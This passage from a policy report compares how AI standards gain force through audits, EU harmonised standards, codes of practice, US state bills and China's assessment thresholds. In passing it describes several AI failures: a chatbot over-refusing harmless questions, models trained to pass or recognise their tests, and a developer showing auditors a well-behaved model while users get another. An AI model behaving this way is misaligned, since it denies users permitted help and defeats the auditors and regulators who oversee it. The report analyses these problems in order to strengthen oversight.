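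The four layers allow a company to choose and pay its own auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the trial there. Lenient auditors would have an advantage in this market too. If each company also writes its own controls, auditors could report full compliance at two companies with very different levels of safety.

Some of the technology for the internal controls exists. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examines 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting how people use AI models after training, and finds that large providers already use the basic technology behind 15 of them. But he rates this technology as ready only where the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skills. A voluntary accord can help a company that wants to control its models, but it can't make other companies do so.

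The accord also does not apply to companies that never signed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese or European developer signed. Of the three companies with failing grades in the July index, only xAI is covered.

On 3 December, officials met the six companies to discuss implementing the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates the White House announced.

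| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to monitor than the commitments of 2023, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so a company could hire its auditor first and then decide what the auditor will check. A company that misses a date may be embarrassed, but the accord gives nobody the power to penalise it.

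## Laws that give AI standards legal force

Unlike the White House accord, the European Union's AI Act backs its standards with regulators and fines. Firms can choose whether to follow a standard, but they must obey the law it supports. The Act therefore shows more about what standards and enforcement each contribute when a law combines them than about whether standards can replace enforcement.

### How a European standard gets its legal effect

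Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. The firm must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, let people oversee the system, and make it accurate and secure enough. The Act does not set an acceptable error rate or a way to measure it. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, the European Commission explains that EU product laws have worked this way since 1985, setting the essential requirements and leaving the technical detail to standards.

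In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write standards for high-risk AI, and it amended the request in 2025 to match the final Act. Experts appointed by national standards bodies draft the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how the drafters choose between "shall", which creates a requirement, and "should", which creates only a recommendation. An annex links the standard's requirements to the legal provisions they support. Outsiders can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote on it.

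The Commission had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21 at the time of its reply. They explain the law to the experts but do not draft or vote. Once a standard is finished, the Commission uses a checklist to assess whether it reflects the law. The checklist covers, for example, whether the tests are reproducible and whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices. A trial review in February 2025 found problems with how detailed the draft requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

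If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which creates the presumption of conformity for the requirements the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai explain that this shifts the burden of evidence. The firm can point to a method the Commission has already assessed instead of defending its own line by line. It may still use its own method, but must then show that the method is adequate.

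National authorities can demand the firm's records, test its software and order it off the market. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Authorities can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people, so the presumption of conformity does not protect a product from recall.

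The hiring-software firm does not need a certificate for any of this, because the Act lets it assess its own conformity. A provider of remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd, may do the same only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs an outside assessment. Here conformity to a standard replaces one kind of outside check, although the authorities can still inspect the system later.

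A shared standard can also reduce the time inspections take. Suppose an authority oversees 100 firms and has 400 days of inspectors' time a year. Checking a firm takes 40 days if every firm uses its own method and 10 days if they all follow the same standard. A firm saves €3 million by ignoring a requirement, an inspection always detects this, and the fine is €15 million.

| Invented figures | Firms checked per year | Expected fine for a firm that ignores the rule |
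|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, no shared standard | 10 | €1.5 million |
| Inspectors and a shared standard | 40 | €6 million |
| Shared standard, no inspectors | 0 | €0 |

The expected fine is larger than the saving only in the second row. The standard makes the same inspectors four times as effective but deters nobody without them, so in this example it complements enforcement. But if the standard contains the wrong questions, inspectors will ask them at 40 firms instead of 10.

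### The first citation, and why ISO/IEC 42001 has no such effect

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first AI standard to complete this process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and its citation appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* (2026).

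The presumption covers Article 17 of the AI Act, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for designing and testing them, managing data, monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) states that the standard applies to every sector and belongs to a set of related standards.

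CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says EN 18286 also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. But the Act has separate articles on these subjects, and a presumption of conformity with Article 17 does not extend to them. The hiring-software firm can therefore rely on EN 18286 to show that it has a procedure for checking its data, but it must show in some other way that the data are good enough.

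A general standard is also unlikely to settle what error rate is acceptable. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a rate of missed cases tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define test methods and sector-specific standards to set the limits. Until there is a standard for hiring, the firm has to choose its own limit and be ready to defend it to an authority.

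They also propose a looser definition of a reproducible test, because an AI model can give different answers to the same question. Two laboratories could get different outputs, as long as the properties they measure stay within a stated range. If one laboratory measured 92 per cent accuracy and the range was two points either way, a second laboratory that found 85 per cent would have reason to suspect an error. This would make something like Gujarat's back-checks possible for AI, though it would not help if the model recognised both tests.

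EN 18286 is a management-system standard, and the record of Responsible Care gives little reason to expect such a standard to reduce harm by itself. But European law also sets requirements for the AI system itself. Neither these requirements nor Article 17 applies yet, so following EN 18286 does not yet protect a firm from any penalty.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers much of the same ground, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17. It found fundamental differences in how the two texts define risk and in the purposes of their management systems. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a company's risk of losing a market, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the chatbot's developer could accept the danger of malware because a rival was about to launch, but the AI Act's definition provides no obvious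 basis for considering the rival's launch date.

The difference is smaller in practice than in the definitions, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires firms to assess effects on people and society. A certified firm will probably have many of the documents that Article 17 requires, but it must persuade an authority that they are sufficient. A firm that follows EN 18286 starts with a legal presumption that it complies. Bisconti and Galisai think European standards should reuse international clauses where they can and add precise requirements where European law demands more.

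### When the law waited for its standards

The AI Act's main high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By February the Commission had told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about late standards and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties so that standards and other support could be put in place. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU law.

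The Act did not make its duties depend on standards. The hiring-software firm could have devised its own tests and defended them. But thousands of firms would have had to do the same, and authorities would have had to judge each attempt without common criteria. Legislators evidently considered this worse than waiting. Standards need enforcement to deter anyone, but enforcement can also depend on standards, and in this case the law did not start on time because they were missing.

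Many experts who can write AI standards work for companies that the standards will affect, and these companies have less reason to hurry if late standards postpone the law. That does not show that anybody in JTC 21 worked slowly on purpose. Bisconti and Galisai describe many technical difficulties, such as models that change after release, providers that often do not control all their data, and immature evaluation methods. The Commission first proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards were ready, with a final date in case they never were. The fixed dates in the Omnibus weaken the incentive to delay, provided that legislators do not postpone them again.

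The Commission could also write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. In February it had no plans to do so and preferred to fill gaps with guidance, though it said it might reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. This is understandable, since the Commission would need much of the same expertise, but a credible threat to write its own specifications might have made the private bodies work faster.

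In October 2026 the Commission proposed a wider reform of European standardisation, aimed at cutting the average time for developing a standard from about six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission would set clearer deadlines, clarify when it can use common specifications and let other standards organisations contribute. Firms could also use interim results to help show conformity before a standard is complete. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree.

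Even the new target would be slow for AI. EN 18286 took about three years from the Commission's first request to its citation, faster than the proposed average, but still missed the original deadline. Using interim results might help more, though firms would then rely on texts that had received less scrutiny.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

A separate part of the AI Act covers large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must document them, and the providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. These duties have applied since August 2025, before harmonised standards were ready. Independent experts instead drafted a code of practice, with contributions from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it in July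 2025.

Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. The Act therefore still binds Meta, which refused to sign the code when it came out, and xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. A provider can use the code to demonstrate compliance, though it does not get the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would give.

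The code also requires a signatory whose model poses systemic risk to write a frontier safety framework, follow it and give it to the Commission's AI Office. The signatory must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and may go ahead only if the model meets that test. The company still sets much of the test, so it could try to raise its limit from 5 to 15 per cent, as the chatbot's developer did, but it would have to justify the change to a regulator that can disagree.

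Parts of the code are still vague enough to need interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines the commitment on who manages systemic risk inside a company. The code requires each provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The report identifies this requirement as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification and provides a detailed checklist. The Future of Life Institute's experts found a related weakness in companies' own rules, which often left unclear who could stop a release. Assigning the responsibilities makes it easier to establish who failed, but does not guarantee that the person in charge of oversight can overrule the chief executive.

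Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with €20 billion in turnover would be €600 million.

Companies may not believe the Commission will use these powers. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. Fines for AI providers within the first few months would therefore have been surprising, and their absence would be weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be. The fuller frameworks that appeared near the legal deadlines suggest that the Commission's powers can influence companies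 before any fine. But in Gujarat, extra inspections without a serious prospect of punishment had no clear effect on pollution.

### Private authors of public rules

Once the Commission cites a standard, a document written by private organisations has consequences in public law. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in a complaint to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards, and that the Commission should disclose the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025) records that she opened an inquiry that September.

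The complaint relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor their development. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. The Commission replies that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the ruling on access does not apply to drafts or minutes. Disclosing them could also harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell the finished documents.

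The legal distinction is clear but does little to answer the practical objection. By the time a standard becomes part of the law, the people who drafted it have already made the choices that the public might have wanted to influence. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they aren't told which organisation proposed a lenient clause. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, a code of conduct forbids them from revealing one another's affiliations without consent.

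The two sides also disagree about who takes part. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is limited evidence against corporate domination, because the Commission has no official statistics, an "independent" expert may have corporate clients, and a company that pays someone to work on standards full time can have more influence than several volunteers. The Commission also argues that industry has a proper role because it has the technical knowledge and will be the standards' main user.

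Public funding partly corrects the imbalance. The EU gives about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests, for their work on standards in all fields. The organisation for small firms leads the working group responsible for the quality-management standard. But the Commission acknowledges that such groups struggle with the length and cost of the standard-setting process.

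On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She cannot force the Commission to comply. The October reform proposal partly addresses the complaint. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) reports that it would strengthen duties to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, add transparency requirements, and create registers to help people find the standards that support EU law.

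The European Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard, and member states and the European Parliament can object to one it has cited. Both safeguards require officials who understand AI well enough to recognize a weak standard. A government without such officials would struggle to supervise the private bodies that write standards, which limits how far countries with weak institutions could copy the European system.

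### Breast implants that passed every audit

A strong law can also give people too much confidence in certification. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants that contained cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received them. European law required an outside body to approve the implants' design and the company's quality system, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

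TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. The auditors did not examine PIP's business records or have finished implants tested. The purchase records could have shown that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, French government inspectors visited the factory and uncovered the fraud.

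| | Certifier's audits | Government inspection in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The certifier, under its contract with PIP | The regulator, after reports of harm |
| What it relied on | Documents and announced visits | Evidence from surgeons and from the factory |
| Result | Certificate kept | Implants withdrawn |

A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013. Because the company had gone bankrupt, many women sued the certifier for compensation. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by a German patient, that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. Whether patients could claim damages would depend on national law. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

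PIP deceived its auditors deliberately, but their methods made this easy. PIP chose and paid its certifier, knew when the auditors were coming and controlled what they saw, much as firms do with ISO 9001 audits. The EU later required certifiers of such devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. Penalties had existed all along, but they could not deter PIP much while nobody collected the evidence needed to impose them. We cannot tell from one scandal how often certification fails.

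An AI developer could similarly show an auditor a well-behaved version of a model and give customers a different one. To detect this, an auditor would need to test, without warning, the version customers use and compare it with the developer's records. Most providers of high-risk AI in the EU will assess themselves, so they won't face even the announced visits that PIP did. Inspections by national authorities are therefore more important for AI than they were for implants.

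### American states: audits without a common standard

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so several states are designing their own schemes. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo annual audits from 2028, which no voluntary standard can do. How much the audits protect the public depends on who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor applies an outside standard or only the company's own safety framework.

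Connecticut has chosen to pilot independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against stated safety objectives. The idea resembles Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets. A pilot lets the state find problems before many developers depend on the system, though the developers who volunteer may be those with the least to hide. Connecticut could also use the pilot to test LawAI's objection to letting developers choose their verifiers. It could assign some verifiers at random and have others repeat part of their work, as in Gujarat.

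SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. An early version would also have given certified developers a defence in court if their AI injured someone or damaged property. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

The legal defence in SB 813 comes closest to letting a certificate replace a court. The safeguard in the earlier example costs $600,000 and avoids $1 million of expected harm a year. A developer that must compensate every victim will pay for it, but not if a certificate defeats half or more of all claims. The developer will then adopt the safeguard only if its certifier requires it, and a developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to avoid one that does.

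Supporters of a legal defence for certified developers can argue that courts are slow, that juries know little about AI, and that developers need a reason to submit to certification. These points are reasonable where certifiers are strict. A rule that counted certification in a developer's favour, but let victims show that the certifier had missed an obvious danger, would keep more pressure on developers and certifiers than such a defence would.

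Other states have already named standards in legislation. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, included a similar defence that named ISO/IEC 42001, a standard the European Commission considers unsuitable for its own purposes. Colorado legislators postponed the law before it took effect.

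### China: a voluntary standard as an entrance exam

China has gone further than the EU or the American states in using numerical limits. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if the service can influence public opinion, as most chatbots can. In February 2024, the national committee for cybersecurity standards published a document explaining how to do the assessment. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. The standard is recommended, as the "T" indicates, but a company that ignores it risks not getting its service approved.

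The 2024 document sets these minimum results, among others:

| What the assessor samples | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

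The developer that raised its own threshold from 5 to 15 per cent could not have raised these limits, because companies do not set them. The limit in the last row also prevents one form of specification overfitting, since the chatbot that learned to refuse 20 per cent of harmless questions would fail, however many malicious requests it refused. But companies can write their own test questions and carry out their own assessments, so they could still train a model to pass. The authorities can reduce this risk by asking their own questions before they approve a service.

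The tests are poorly suited to rare disasters. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and pass, which may be tolerable for mild insults but not for instructions that help someone start an epidemic. The standard's list of risks also reflects the Chinese government's priorities. It covers discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct, but begins with content that violates "core socialist values", including challenges to the political system. Strictly enforcing a standard protects the public only from the harms it covers, and in China it also means enforcing censorship.

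The approval rules apply to services offered to the public in China. A developer that uses a powerful model only inside the company, or offers it only abroad, does not need this approval.
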